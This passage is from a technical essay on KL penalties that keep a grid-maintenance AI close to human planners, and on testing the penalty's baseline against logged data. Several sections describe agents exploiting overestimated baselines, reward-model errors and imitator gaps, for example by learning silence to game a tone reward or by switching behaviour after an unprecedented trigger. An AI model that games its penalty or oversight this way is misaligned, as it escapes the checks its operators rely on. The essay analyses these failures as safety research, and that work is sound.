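If both reference probabilities were a hundred times smaller, the true rate would be one in a million and the forecast one in 10,000. The intended penalty for the same schedule would be 1.056 nats, and the penalty applied would be 0.596. The shortfall would still be about 0.46, because it depends mainly on the ratio of Q̂ to Q. But the number of cases needed to reject the forecast depends on Q̂ itself, and ruling out a rate of 0.0001 takes about 30,000 outage-free district-weeks. To collect them, the planners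 would have to run all 100 districts for nearly six years, during which the AI would control nothing. This figure assumes that district-weeks are independent. If severe outages come from storms that hit many districts at once, the operator would need even longer.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a general limit of this kind. An event with a probability of at most 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of not appearing in N samples. If someone secretly mixed a 1/N share of P into Q, N reference outcomes would therefore often look the same, yet the divergence from P to the mixture could not exceed ln N. So without further assumptions, N reference outcomes cannot reliably show that a penalty is above ln N nats, even if P is known perfectly. For 30,000 district-weeks the limit is 10.3 nats, but a schedule certain to cause an outage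 that the planners cause one time in a million should receive a penalty of 13.8 nats.

Reweighting the reference cases to resemble the agent's outcomes does not remove the shortage. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that estimating an average over P from samples of Q generally takes about exp(KL(P‖Q)) samples. The divergence is small for one district, but divergences add up over independent districts. If the operator treats a week of the whole grid as one case, the divergence for 100 districts is about 60 nats, and the test needs very roughly 10²⁶ weeks of samples. Testing each district separately avoids this, provided the districts are independent.

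A better scoring rule would not help much either. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that such rules can fail to detect arbitrarily large differences in the tails. For example, if the outcome is the number of homes without power, mixing a tiny share of a heavier-tailed distribution into the forecast would completely change its predictions about the most extreme outages but barely change its expected score. Even for rare events that a score can assess, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the evaluation can require large samples.

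### Why optimization finds overestimates

So far we have taken the AI's schedule as given. But an agent that chooses its schedule to maximize its objective minus the penalty will tend to choose outcomes that Q̂ overestimates.

Let u(y) be the value of an outcome to the agent and β the weight on the penalty. If the agent could bring about any outcome distribution it liked, the best one would be

P(y) ∝ Q̂(y) · exp(u(y)/β)

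*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives this formula for language models, where Q̂ is the original model's distribution over texts. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, writes it as a ratio, which shows that two outcomes equally valuable to the agent have the same relative probability under the optimum as under the reference model. If Q̂ overestimates an outcome's probability a hundredfold, that outcome therefore becomes a hundred times as likely, relative to the others, as it would be with the correct baseline.

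On the grid, suppose the AI's objective counts only maintenance savings, and weeks that end in severe outages score 2.4β higher on it than other weeks. With the predicted baseline of 0.01, the optimal outage probability is 0.1, the figure in the table. With the true baseline of 0.0001, it is 0.0011. The agent can exploit the error without detecting it, because the error lowers the penalty on the harmful schedule and any sufficiently thorough search will find that schedule. A real agent can produce only the distributions that result from some schedule, so it may be unable to exploit some errors. If the agent also supplies the forecast, it has an incentive to create overestimates as well as exploit them.

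The same thing happens when the error is in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of training on human preferences, warns that a reward model can be accurate on average over the observed data and still fail, because optimization concentrates on the regions where its errors are large. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured this in simulated robots. The planner started from a policy cloned from demonstrations and searched for actions that a model of human preferences scored highly. Searching harder cut the true return by up to 76%, while the model still correctly predicted 75% to 97% of held-out preference labels. With human labels, the robot failed to open a drawer in all 20 runs, although the cloned policy alone opened it in all 10 of its runs.

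An exact baseline would not prevent all such failures. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while doing no more good than the original model. The reward models examined in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty does work.

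Errors also accumulate when the baseline comes from running a model forward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan with a model whose one-step predictions are wrong by at most δ in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 a week and δ is 0.0001, then over a ten-week horizon one policy cannot beat another by more than 0.01 in the model and lose to it by more than 0.01 in reality. At 60 weeks, that margin grows to about 0.36. The result concerns rewards, but it suggests that the never-deployed baseline needs a much more accurate model than a stepwise baseline that looks a few weeks ahead.

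### Imitating a trusted policy

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyses a closely related penalty that applies to actions instead of outcomes. The designers want the agent to stay close to a trusted policy, such as human behaviour, but have only a model trained to imitate that policy. Language-model developers commonly use this type of penalty, with the original predictive model as the imitator.

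An agent that diverges little from the imitator can still diverge greatly from the people being imitated. Suppose the planners would never disconnect a hospital, the imitator gives this action a probability of 0.5%, and the agent takes it 0.5% of the time. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, and the planners' divergence from the imitator is 0.005 nats, which would be an excellent test result. But the agent's divergence from the planners is infinite.

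Cohen and colleagues then argue that better imitation may not solve the problem. They study an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrators and initially gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Suppose the records contain no winter in which two ice storms hit the grid on the same day. One hypothesis is that the planners always follow their usual rules. Another is that they follow them until two ice storms coincide, and from then on do whatever maximizes the AI's objective. These hypotheses fit the records equally well, so more data from ordinary winters do not change their relative weight.

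When the two storms arrive, the agent can start behaving as the second hypothesis predicts. If that hypothesis takes 20 more bits of code than the first, this adds at most about 14 nats to the agent's total penalty, however long the behavior continues. Events that are both simple and unprecedented become rarer as the records grow, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the decline is extremely slow.

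They also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. Mixtral also served as the baseline, and each agent had a budget of 10 or 20 nats of divergence from it per conversation. The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the tone model gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The switch to silence used up most of the budget in the first few replies, after which staying silent added very little divergence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the baseline's teaching better than that of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

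The 10-nat agents also drifted toward silence, but less completely. With that budget, an agent can always show a pattern that appears in about one in 22,000 baseline conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly respond to a student's remarks with silence, so the divergence from real teachers was probably above 10 nats, though nobody counted such teachers. The experiment shows an agent finding and amplifying behaviour that a good predictive model had failed to rule out. It did not test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is generally simple, and Cohen and colleagues considered the models of the time too weak to show the full failure.

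### Limiting how far the agent can move

The undercharge has a limit if no outcome can become much more likely under the agent than under the reference policy. Suppose P(y) ≤ Q(y)/q for every outcome. Then

KL(P‖Q) − KL(P‖Q̂) ≤ TV(Q, Q̂) / q

where TV is the total variation distance. The proof, also an original derivation, has three steps:

1. The undercharge is Σ P log(Q̂/Q). Since log x is never more than x − 1, this is at most Σ P (Q̂ − Q)/Q.
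2. Dropping the outcomes where Q̂ is below Q can only increase the sum, because their terms are negative.
3. In the remaining terms P/Q is at most 1/q, so the sum is at most 1/q times the total amount by which Q̂ exceeds Q. That total is the total variation distance.

If each schedule has the same effects whoever chooses it, a quantilizer's limit on schedules also applies to outcomes, so the quantilizer satisfies the condition without anyone knowing Q.

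In the example, the distance between Q and Q̂ is 0.0099. With q = 0.1, the penalty can be at most 0.099 nats too low, and the AI cannot raise the outage probability above 0.001. At that maximum, the forecast makes the penalty slightly too high, at 0.0067 nats instead of 0.0014. Without the limit, a schedule with an outage probability of 0.1 makes outages 1,000 times as likely as under the planners. The bound still holds, but at 9.9 nats it is too loose to be useful.

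The limit makes reference cases informative because it keeps the agent from going far beyond them. *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2016) reaches a similar conclusion about estimating KL divergence from samples. Every method has infinite worst-case error if P/Q is unlimited, but with a limit, the number of reference samples needed grows in proportion to that limit. Allowing the agent to make outcomes 100 times as likely instead of ten therefore requires about ten times as many reference samples.

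Bakshi and Bose prove a bound that uses the size of the forecast's errors instead of a fixed limit. The average error under P differs from the average under Q by at most the standard deviation of the error on reference cases, multiplied by the square root of the chi-squared divergence (the average over Q of (P/Q − 1)²). In the outage example, the standard deviation is 0.046 and the square root is 10. Their product, 0.46, equals the gap between the two averages, as it always does when there are only two outcomes. But the standard deviation depends heavily on the rare outages, so a sample without any would underestimate it.

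Both bounds apply to a single choice or to a whole sequence treated as one choice. A quantilizer that makes a fresh draw each week with q = 0.1 can make a given five-week sequence of schedules 100,000 times as likely as it was under the planners. To keep the limit at ten times over five weeks, the operator would need a q of about 0.63 each week, which leaves the AI little room to improve on the planners.

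### Charging too much

An error in the other direction can penalise ordinary behaviour. If the planners have severe outages in 1% of weeks but the forecast is 0.01%, an AI that copied the planners exactly would receive a penalty of 0.036 nats, when it should receive none. It would have a reason to devote substantial resources to preventing outages that the planners accept, or to avoid useful work that carries ordinary risks. An operator frustrated by this might lower β, which would weaken the penalty for everything else.

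Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this problem in simulated robots. Their reference policies were neural networks trained on expert demonstrations, which predicted an average action and a variance. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the variance collapsed toward zero when it should have grown. One term of the KL penalty is the squared distance between the agent's average action and the predicted one, divided by twice the predicted variance. For a distance of 1, that term is 50 when the predicted standard deviation is 0.1 and 5,000 when it is 0.01. The agents learned slowly and unstably as a result. Setting a minimum variance would stop the penalty from growing so large, but the penalty would still pull the agent toward poor predictions. Rudner and colleagues got better results from a method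 whose predicted variance increases in situations unlike the demonstrations.

If the predicted probability of an outcome the agent might produce is zero, the penalty is infinite. This happens easily when a forecaster simply counts past cases. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) explains that a possible outcome may never have appeared in the sample.

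Han and colleagues analyse a simple repair that replaces a count of zero in n cases with a count of one. On the grid, this can turn a penalty that is too large into one that is too small. If 300 reference cases contain no severe outage and the true rate is one in a million, the repaired estimate is one in 300. The penalty for a schedule with an outage probability of 0.1 would then be about 0.25 nats instead of 1.06.

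Cohen and colleagues propose a baseline that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any model that remains plausible given the data. If the true model is one of the plausible ones, no action gets more than its true probability, so the penalty may be too large but is never too small. With plausible outage forecasts of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, the penalty for the schedule in the table would be 0.605 nats, just above the intended 0.596.

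The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and if the models' predictions differ enough, the penalty may be too large for every action, so the agent would have to ask a person what to do. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that such requests become rare over time, but in 2024 they knew of no practical way to build the baseline for a large model. The guarantee also fails if all the plausible models make the same overestimate.

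### Penalties that depend less on rare outcomes

Some other penalties are much less sensitive to errors in Q̂. Armstrong and Levinstein's R is the largest gap between two probabilities, so an error in the baseline changes it by at most the largest error in any predicted probability. In the outage example, R should be 0.0999 but comes out as 0.09.

A total variation penalty is robust to errors in the baseline because it gives little weight to rare outcomes. Raising the probability of a severe outage from 0.0001 to 0.1 adds the same penalty as raising the probability of a minor one from 0.3 to 0.3999. Cohen and colleagues prove that when total variation distance is limited rather than penalized, even with a perfect baseline, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the agent's objective, which are the ones the designers are worried about. A KL penalty at least rules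 out actions that have zero probability under the baseline, when the baseline is correct.

Reversing the KL penalty to KL(Q‖P) has a similar drawback. The reversed penalty averages over reference outcomes, so the operator could estimate how it changes with P from records of the planners' schedule, without a separate forecast. But if the planners never caused severe outages and the AI caused them in 10% of weeks, the reversed penalty would be only 0.105 nats, while the original would be infinite.

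## Testing the baseline on logged data

Operators usually keep records of past decisions and their results, so the easiest way to test Q̂ is to compare it with those records. This is straightforward for the years before the AI arrived, when the planners made every decision. The share of district-weeks with a large outage in those years is a direct estimate of Q. But Q changes over time. By week 60 the AI has replaced some equipment and let other equipment age, so the grid is no longer the one on which a rate from two years ago was measured. Recent records are from the present grid, but the AI made some or all of the decisions in them.

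Off-policy evaluation means estimating how one policy would perform from data collected under another. Researchers usually use it to evaluate a new policy. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives the example of a doctor who assesses a new treatment using the records of patients on the standard one. To check a baseline while an agent is running, the operator must do the reverse and evaluate the old policy from the new policy's records.

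### Reweighting the log

Each entry in the log needs the context x (what the decision-maker knew, such as the age of the equipment), the action a, the outcome y, and the probability π_b(a|x) with which the policy in charge chose that action. Organisations often fail to record the probability. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) notes that recording it may be impossible when a policy mixes machine learning with hand-coded business rules.

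Suppose the grid operator phases in the AI by lottery. Each week, a district with old equipment gets the AI's schedule with probability 0.9, and a district with new equipment gets it with probability 0.1. As before, half the districts are old, and under the planners' schedule the old ones have a large outage in 1.6% of weeks and the new ones in 0.4%. After 100 weeks, the log would look roughly like this:

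| | Old districts | New districts |
|---|---|---|
| All district-weeks | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| District-weeks under the planners' schedule | 500 | 4,500 |
| Outages in those district-weeks | 8 | 18 |

A plain count gives 26 outages in 5,000 district-weeks under the planners, or 0.52%, about half the true average of 1%. The importance-weighted estimate corrects for the lottery:

Q̂(outage) = (1/n) Σ wᵢyᵢ, where wᵢ = π0(aᵢ|xᵢ) / π_b(aᵢ|xᵢ)

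The sum runs over all n district-weeks, and y is 1 for an outage and 0 otherwise. The reference policy always uses the planners' schedule, so a week under that schedule has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 in an old district and 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 in a new one. Weeks under the AI's schedule have a weight of zero. The 8 outages in old districts count as 80 and the 18 in new districts count as 20, so the estimate is 100/10,000, or 1%.

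The AI's own weeks are mostly in old districts, so the baseline for those weeks is higher. To get the same mix of equipment, the analyst multiplies each weight by the probability that the AI would have had that district, which gives weights of 9 and 0.11. The reweighted baseline is 74 outages in 5,000 district-weeks, or 1.48%.

None of this requires a theory of how weather and wear cause outages. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou et al., 2013) explains that those mechanisms are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio and leave only the probabilities of the actions. Rerunning history in a simulator, by contrast, requires knowing every mechanism between the action and the outcome.

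### Adding a model

Importance weighting can be noisy. In the log above, 8 outages account for four-fifths of the estimate. The direct method avoids weights. It fits a model q̂(x, a) that predicts the outcome of action a in context x, then averages the predictions for the actions the reference policy would take. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which the estimate varies little from sample to sample but has uncontrolled bias, because the model learned from situations reached under another policy.

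The doubly robust estimate starts with the model and uses the weights to correct it:

Q̂ = (1/n) Σ [ q̂(xᵢ, π0) + wᵢ(yᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

q̂(x, π0) is the model's prediction for the reference policy in context x. Suppose the model doesn't account for equipment age and predicts a rate of 0.52% for every week under the planners' schedule. It predicts 2.6 outages in old districts, where the log has 8, and 23.4 in new districts, where the log has 18. After weighting, the shortfall of 5.4 in old districts becomes 54 and the excess of 5.4 in new districts becomes 6. The correction is therefore (54 − 6)/10,000, or 0.48 percentage points, which raises the estimate from 0.52% to 1%.

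The estimate is also right on average when the model is correct and the weights are wrong, because a correct model's errors average to zero in every context. *GrowthHacker* (2025), a paper on automating off-policy evaluation with language-model agents, states the general rule that the estimate is guaranteed to be right on average only if the model or the weights are correct.

### Overlap and hidden knowledge

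One of the two assumptions behind all of these estimates is overlap, which requires π_b(a|x) to be above zero for every action the reference policy might take in context x. The direct method still produces a number where overlap fails, but that number is an extrapolation.

The other assumption is that there is no unmeasured confounding, which Taufiq defines as the logged action depending only on the recorded context and on chance unrelated to anything else. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that an agent learning from its own experience meets this condition because it has access to everything that influenced its actions. A log of another agent's actions may not meet it. They borrow the example of a driver who reacts to the tail lights of the car ahead, in a log that records only the cars' positions and speeds. The log therefore omits a fact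 that affected both the driver's decision and the risk of a crash.

The planners' unrecorded knowledge causes trouble even when the test uses a complete AI log, which seems the better choice because the operator can store every input the AI used. Suppose a transformer is about to fail in 1% of district-weeks. An engineer on site can hear it humming, so the planners send a crew in exactly those weeks and never have an outage. The AI cannot hear the hum and sends crews at random, so its log correctly shows how often outages occur with and without a crew.

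An analyst who knows only that the planners send a crew in 1% of weeks would model them as choosing those weeks at random. In that model, crews miss 99% of the failing transformers, so the estimated outage rate is 0.99% instead of zero. That is the rate for a policy that sends crews as often as the planners do but doesn't use what they know. Overestimating the rate is the dangerous error for the penalty.

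### From an average to a distribution

Most off-policy work estimates an average, whereas the KL penalty needs the probability of every outcome. The analyst can get these probabilities by replacing the outcome with an indicator that is 1 when a particular outcome y occurs and 0 otherwise:

Q̂(y) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · 1[yᵢ = y]

If the outcome is the number of homes without power, the same method gives the weighted share of weeks with at most 100 homes affected, at most 1,000, and so on. Taufiq describes a 2021 estimator by Chandak and colleagues that works this way. Imbens and Xu (2024) point out in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* that overlap and the absence of confounding are enough to determine the full distribution of outcomes under each action. The method therefore works for the KL penalty, but not for a charge on each avoidable outage, because that charge depends on how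 outcomes under different actions pair up.

Taking logarithms of these estimates causes problems. As with simple counts, an outcome missing from the weighted part of the logged data makes the penalty infinite. A doubly robust estimate for a rare outcome can be negative, since a negative correction may be larger in size than the model's prediction. The weighted shares may also not add up to one, which analysts often fix by dividing by the total weight, a step called self-normalization.

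Researchers are also developing methods that model the distribution directly. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) fits the quantiles of the outcome instead of its average. In 400 simulated trials with very heavy-tailed rewards, all of its estimates of the mean fell between −0.2 and 0.2, while many from a conventional neural network fell outside that range. Because the experiment measured the accuracy of estimates of the mean, it is weak evidence about how well the method estimates the small tail probabilities a penalty depends on.

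### What a quantilizer's log leaves out

Overlap can hold in one direction and fail in the other. For example, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws only from the best tenth of the planners' schedules, so the planners could produce any schedule it picks, but it would never pick most of theirs.

If the planners produced the log, it can contain every schedule the quantilizer might choose. Schedules in the top tenth get a weight of 10 and the rest get zero, so no weight exceeds 1/q. The operator can estimate the quantilizer's outage rate from the log before switching it on. Only a tenth of the log is useful for this, so 10,000 logged district-weeks provide about as much information as 1,000 under the quantilizer.

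If we ignore the schedule at the cut-off, every schedule in a log produced by the quantilizer has a weight of q, or 0.1, and 90% of what the planners would have done never appears. If the quantilizer has outages in 2% of weeks, the top tenth of schedules contributes 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the planners' outage rate. The other nine-tenths could contribute anything from 0 to 0.9. The log is therefore consistent with any reference outage rate from 0.2% to 90.2%, and running the quantilizer for longer would not narrow that range.

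Self-normalization would hide this problem. When every weight is 0.1, dividing by the total weight gives the unweighted average over the log, which is the quantilizer's outage rate. The same is true of every other outcome, so Q̂ would equal P and the KL penalty would be zero whatever the quantilizer did. The operator can detect this by checking the average weight before dividing. That average should be close to 1 when the log covers the reference policy, and here it is 0.1.

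### Too few samples or actions never tried

Bottou and colleagues, who worked on the placement of advertisements in the Bing search engine, built this distinction into their confidence intervals. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose a maximum acceptable weight and drop every sample above it. They got consistent results by using the fifth-largest weight in the data as the maximum.
2. Calculate the weighted average of the remaining samples. The sampling error of this average gives what they call the outer interval.
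3. Add up the remaining weights and divide by the number of samples. This gives W, the share of the reference policy's behaviour that the log covers adequately. If outcomes lie between 0 and M, the uncovered part adds between 0 and M(1 − W) to the average, which gives the inner interval.

When the outer interval is wide, the operator needs more data of the same kind. A wide inner interval means that the log lacks the actions in question, so the operator needs different data. For the quantilizer's log, W is 0.1, so the inner interval is 0.9 wide.

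Bottou and colleagues tested the method on the reserve, the minimum score an advertisement needs to appear above the search results. For five weeks, Bing multiplied the reserve on some of its traffic by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and logged 22 million pages. They used this log to estimate how many advertisements, clicks and dollars per page other reserve levels would have produced. They also ran a separate stream of traffic with reserves about 18% lower, and its results closely matched the estimates. The inner intervals widened sharply for reserve levels outside the range the random numbers covered.

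Few logs are this favourable. The engineers had designed the randomness themselves, so they knew every probability exactly and nothing could confound it.

### Weights over a sequence of decisions

Bottou and colleagues treated each page view as a separate trial. They say this isolation assumption needs constant scrutiny, since annoying advertisements on one page may drive a user away from later ones. Maintenance violates the assumption because work done in one week affects the grid in later weeks. Reweighting single weeks shows what would happen if the planners took over the grid for one week, in the condition the AI had left it. This amounts to a stepwise baseline that looks one week ahead.

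To look further ahead, the analyst has to reweight whole sequences, and the weight of a sequence is the product of its weekly weights:

w = Π π0(aₜ|xₜ) / π_b(aₜ|xₜ)

Even when two policies are similar, a weighted log from one soon becomes a poor substitute for data from the other as the sequences get longer. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is a common measure of how much a weighted sample is worth. If each weekly weight is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal chances, each extra week divides the effective sample size by 1.25 in large samples. A log of 10,000 ten-week sequences is then worth about 1,070 sequences from the reference policy itself. A log of 10,000 sixty-week sequences is worth less than one, and a grid with 100 districts does not have that many sequences.

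The bound on a quantilizer's weights gives little protection here. With q = 0.1 and a new draw each week, only one in 100,000 of the planners' five-week sequences would stay in the top tenth throughout. A year of records from 100 districts contains about 1,000 separate five-week stretches, so it would probably include no such sequence.

Taufiq describes methods that avoid the long product by comparing how often each state occurs under the two policies. They help when a state includes everything relevant about the past, which on a grid would include the wear on every transformer. For single decisions, Taufiq proposes weighting each case by how likely its outcome is under one policy relative to the other. For the agent's log, that weight is Q(y)/P(y), and the KL penalty is the average of its logarithm. Weighting by outcome reduces the variance, but the analyst still has to estimate the ratio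 from logged actions.

For these reasons, a stepwise baseline over a few weeks is much easier to test on logs than a never-deployed baseline in week 60, which depends almost entirely on a model.

### Results on benchmarks

Researchers need to know the right answer to grade an off-policy estimate. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) explains that ordinary logs don't contain it, because they lack the outcomes of actions nobody took. Most benchmarks therefore use simulated or partly simulated data.

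Fu and colleagues' 2021 benchmark used simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to opening a door with a robotic hand. Each task had at least 10 policies to evaluate, and the researchers ran each policy at least 1,000 times to determine its true value. Some logs covered a wide range of behaviour similar to that of the evaluated policies. Others came from random exploration, human demonstrations or agents that had explored very little. The benchmark did not include logging probabilities, so methods that needed them had to estimate them.

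That choice and the choice of policies affected the results. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) got more accurate estimates from importance weighting and doubly robust methods than the 2021 tests did. It used candidate policies that were more varied and more random, which improves overlap, and it used better information about the logging probabilities.

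Researchers were still using the 2021 benchmark in 2025. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) reports that the best earlier results on it came from a 2024 method that learns a model of the environment. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) tested estimators on long robot-control tasks, with ten target policies in each evaluation. Both papers report the error of the estimates, how well the estimates rank the policies, and how much an operator would lose by choosing the policy with the highest estimate. Only the error matters for a penalty, because an estimator that put every policy's outage rate at twice its true value would rank the policies perfectly but give the wrong baseline.

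In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) studied rules that treat only the highest-scoring fraction of a population. Overlap is a problem for these rules, much as it is for a quantilizer. Li compared six estimators on five datasets and kept every logging probability at 0.02 or higher, so no weight could exceed 50. On data with exact answers, the typical error was about 3% for the direct and doubly robust methods and 5.7% for plain importance weighting.

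The accuracy of importance weighting depended on how often the logging policy took the actions of the rule under evaluation. When the log came from a policy that used the same scores as the rule, the estimate was off by more than 10% in 8% of test cases. When the log came from a policy with unrelated scores, this happened in 32% of cases. (Both figures are for the logging policies with the least randomness.)

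Having to estimate the logging probabilities reduced accuracy even more. Across Li's tests, the share of importance-weighted estimates off by more than 10% rose from 6% to between 37% and 63%, depending on how Li estimated the probabilities. Li considers this a hard case because the artificial logging policy was difficult to reconstruct. The doubly robust estimates barely changed. They also stayed fairly accurate when Li made the outcome model worse. On one simulated dataset, their error rose from 3.7% to 4.9%, while the direct method's error rose from 3.6% to 9.9%.

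An operator wants to know from the log alone whether to trust an estimate. Effective sample size was a useful warning sign when Li compared different ways of collecting data. But an operator normally has a single log, and within a single log it ranked the estimates for different rules in the right direction only 58% of the time. When Li replaced the logging probabilities with one overall average, the cases with the largest effective samples had the largest errors.

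Small percentage errors can also be misleading. In one of Li's datasets, an error of 1.6% of the total outcome equaled 62% of the spread among the available policies. Similarly, a forecast of "no outage" is right in 99% of weeks but contains almost no information about what the AI changed.

Li also found that rules chosen and evaluated on the same data appeared better than they were. Fitting the outcome model on separate data, a common remedy, increased this bias. Choosing the rule on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced it by 58% to 92%. An operator who tunes the AI's schedule against a baseline fitted to the same records would probably need a similar split, because the AI could otherwise exploit chance overestimates in Q̂.

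### The job-training study

In Li's tests, the logging policy used only variables that the estimator also had. Such tests can show the effects of poor overlap but not of hidden causes. To measure the effects of hidden causes, researchers take a randomized experiment, set aside its control group, and try to predict that group's outcomes from other data. This tests a baseline prediction directly, because the control group shows how the treated group would have fared, on average, without the treatment.

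The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known study of this kind in 1986. He used the National Supported Work programme, which randomly assigned people with very poor job prospects to either up to 12 months of training or a control group. Imbens and Xu retell his study and reanalyse the data. In LaLonde's sample of 297 male trainees and 425 male controls, the experiment showed that training raised 1978 earnings by about $886.

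LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys, one with 15,922 men and the other with 2,490. The men in the experiment had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, compared with $14,000 and $19,000 in the surveys. LaLonde used standard regression methods of the time to adjust for differences in age, education, race and earlier earnings. The estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative, as if the training had reduced earnings. Tests of how well each regression fitted the data did little to show which estimates matched the experiment.

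Imbens and Xu applied ten methods, most of them newer, to a subset of 185 trainees whose earnings were known for both 1974 and 1975. They repeated the analysis after restricting both groups to men with comparable backgrounds, which improves overlap.

| Comparison group | Effect in the experiment | Estimates without the experimental controls |
|---|---|---|
| Larger survey, everyone | $1,794 | All positive, several close to the experiment (excluding the unadjusted difference) |
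| Larger survey, comparable men | $1,911 | Centred on the experimental result |
| Smaller survey, everyone | $1,794 | $4 to $2,420 (excluding the unadjusted difference) |
| Smaller survey, comparable men | $306 | All negative, though within sampling error of the experiment |

Without adjustment, training appeared to reduce earnings by $8,497 with the larger survey and by $15,204 with the smaller one. The newer methods removed most of that error, and with better overlap they largely agreed with one another. But their agreement did not show that they were right, because with the smaller survey they agreed on a negative effect that the experiment did not find.

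Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none is possible. The training began after 1975, so it could not have changed earnings in that year. The estimated effect on 1975 earnings was close to zero with the experimental controls, but every method found a large negative effect with either survey. Imbens and Xu conclude that the good results from the larger survey may have given researchers false confidence. Without the experiment, nobody could have known that the larger survey would produce the better estimate.

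Predictions for particular kinds of people were less accurate than the averages. In the experiment, estimated effects for trainees with different backgrounds ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the larger survey, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, even though the average effect was about right. A baseline could similarly give the correct outage rate for the whole grid but badly wrong rates for individual districts.

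Improving overlap also has a drawback. In the larger survey, Imbens and Xu had to drop 21 of the 185 trainees because those 21 had no comparable counterparts. On the grid, this would mean dropping the AI's districts that are unlike any the planners still run. The estimate for the remaining districts would be more reliable, but the dropped districts would have no tested baseline, and they may be where the AI's schedule differs most from past practice.

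### The Facebook comparisons

LaLonde had few variables and a few hundred trainees, so his results don't show whether far more data would solve the problem. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested this on 663 randomized advertising experiments at Facebook. The data covered 7.9 billion user-experiment pairs, with more than 5,000 features describing users and campaigns.

In each experiment, Facebook withheld an advertisement from a random control group. Other users could see it if it won the automatic auction for space on their screens, and in the median experiment 77% of them saw it. Gordon and colleagues set aside the control group and compared users who saw the advertisement with users who could have seen it but did not. They used two methods based on deep learning to adjust for differences between these two groups. One grouped users by their estimated probability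 of seeing the advertisement. The other was double machine learning, which is closely related to the doubly robust estimate.

They measured lift, which is the percentage by which the advertisement raised the rate of some action above what the same users would have done without it. The median lifts were:

| Outcome | Randomized experiment | Double machine learning | Grouping by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
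| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning estimates differed significantly from the experimental results in about three-quarters of the 1,673 comparisons. Both methods usually improved on a raw comparison of users who did and did not see the advertisement, but rarely by enough to match the experimental results.

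An error in the estimated lift corresponds to an error in the predicted baseline. With a true lift of 29%, users who saw the advertisement acted 1.29 times as often as they would have without it. An estimated lift of 83% implies a factor of 1.83, so the predicted baseline is 1.29/1.83, or about 70%, of the true one. For late steps, the predicted baseline is about 85% of the true one. These figures describe a hypothetical campaign with the median lifts, because the medians in each row may come from different experiments.

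Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. The auction uses detailed information about each user and each competing advertisement at the moment it runs, and Facebook does not keep most of that information. They think advertisers and outside firms would do no better, because those groups usually have less data than Facebook.

### Fitting the grid's baseline to logs

How much a 30% baseline error matters depends on the penalty and the size of the AI's real effect. If outages occur in 1% of weeks under the planners and the forecast is 0.7%, an AI that copied the planners exactly would receive a KL penalty of about 0.0006 nats. That is about a seventh of the correct penalty for doubling the outage rate, so the penalty would still distinguish a harmful schedule from a harmless one. It would be much less useful for an AI that changed outage rates by only 5%, because most of the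 penalty would come from the error. These studies also don't test forecasts of very rare outcomes, where the baseline could be wrong by a factor of 100.

The Facebook results also suggest that an operator should not expect to reconstruct the decisions of a complex system, such as an advertising auction or an AI scheduler, from the records it happens to keep. The operator can avoid part of the problem by storing the AI's inputs and the probability of each schedule when the AI makes each decision. It should also record the rule for deciding which districts the AI gets. If managers use their own judgment to choose the districts, they need to write down their reasons, or the log will have the same weakness as LaLonde's surveys.

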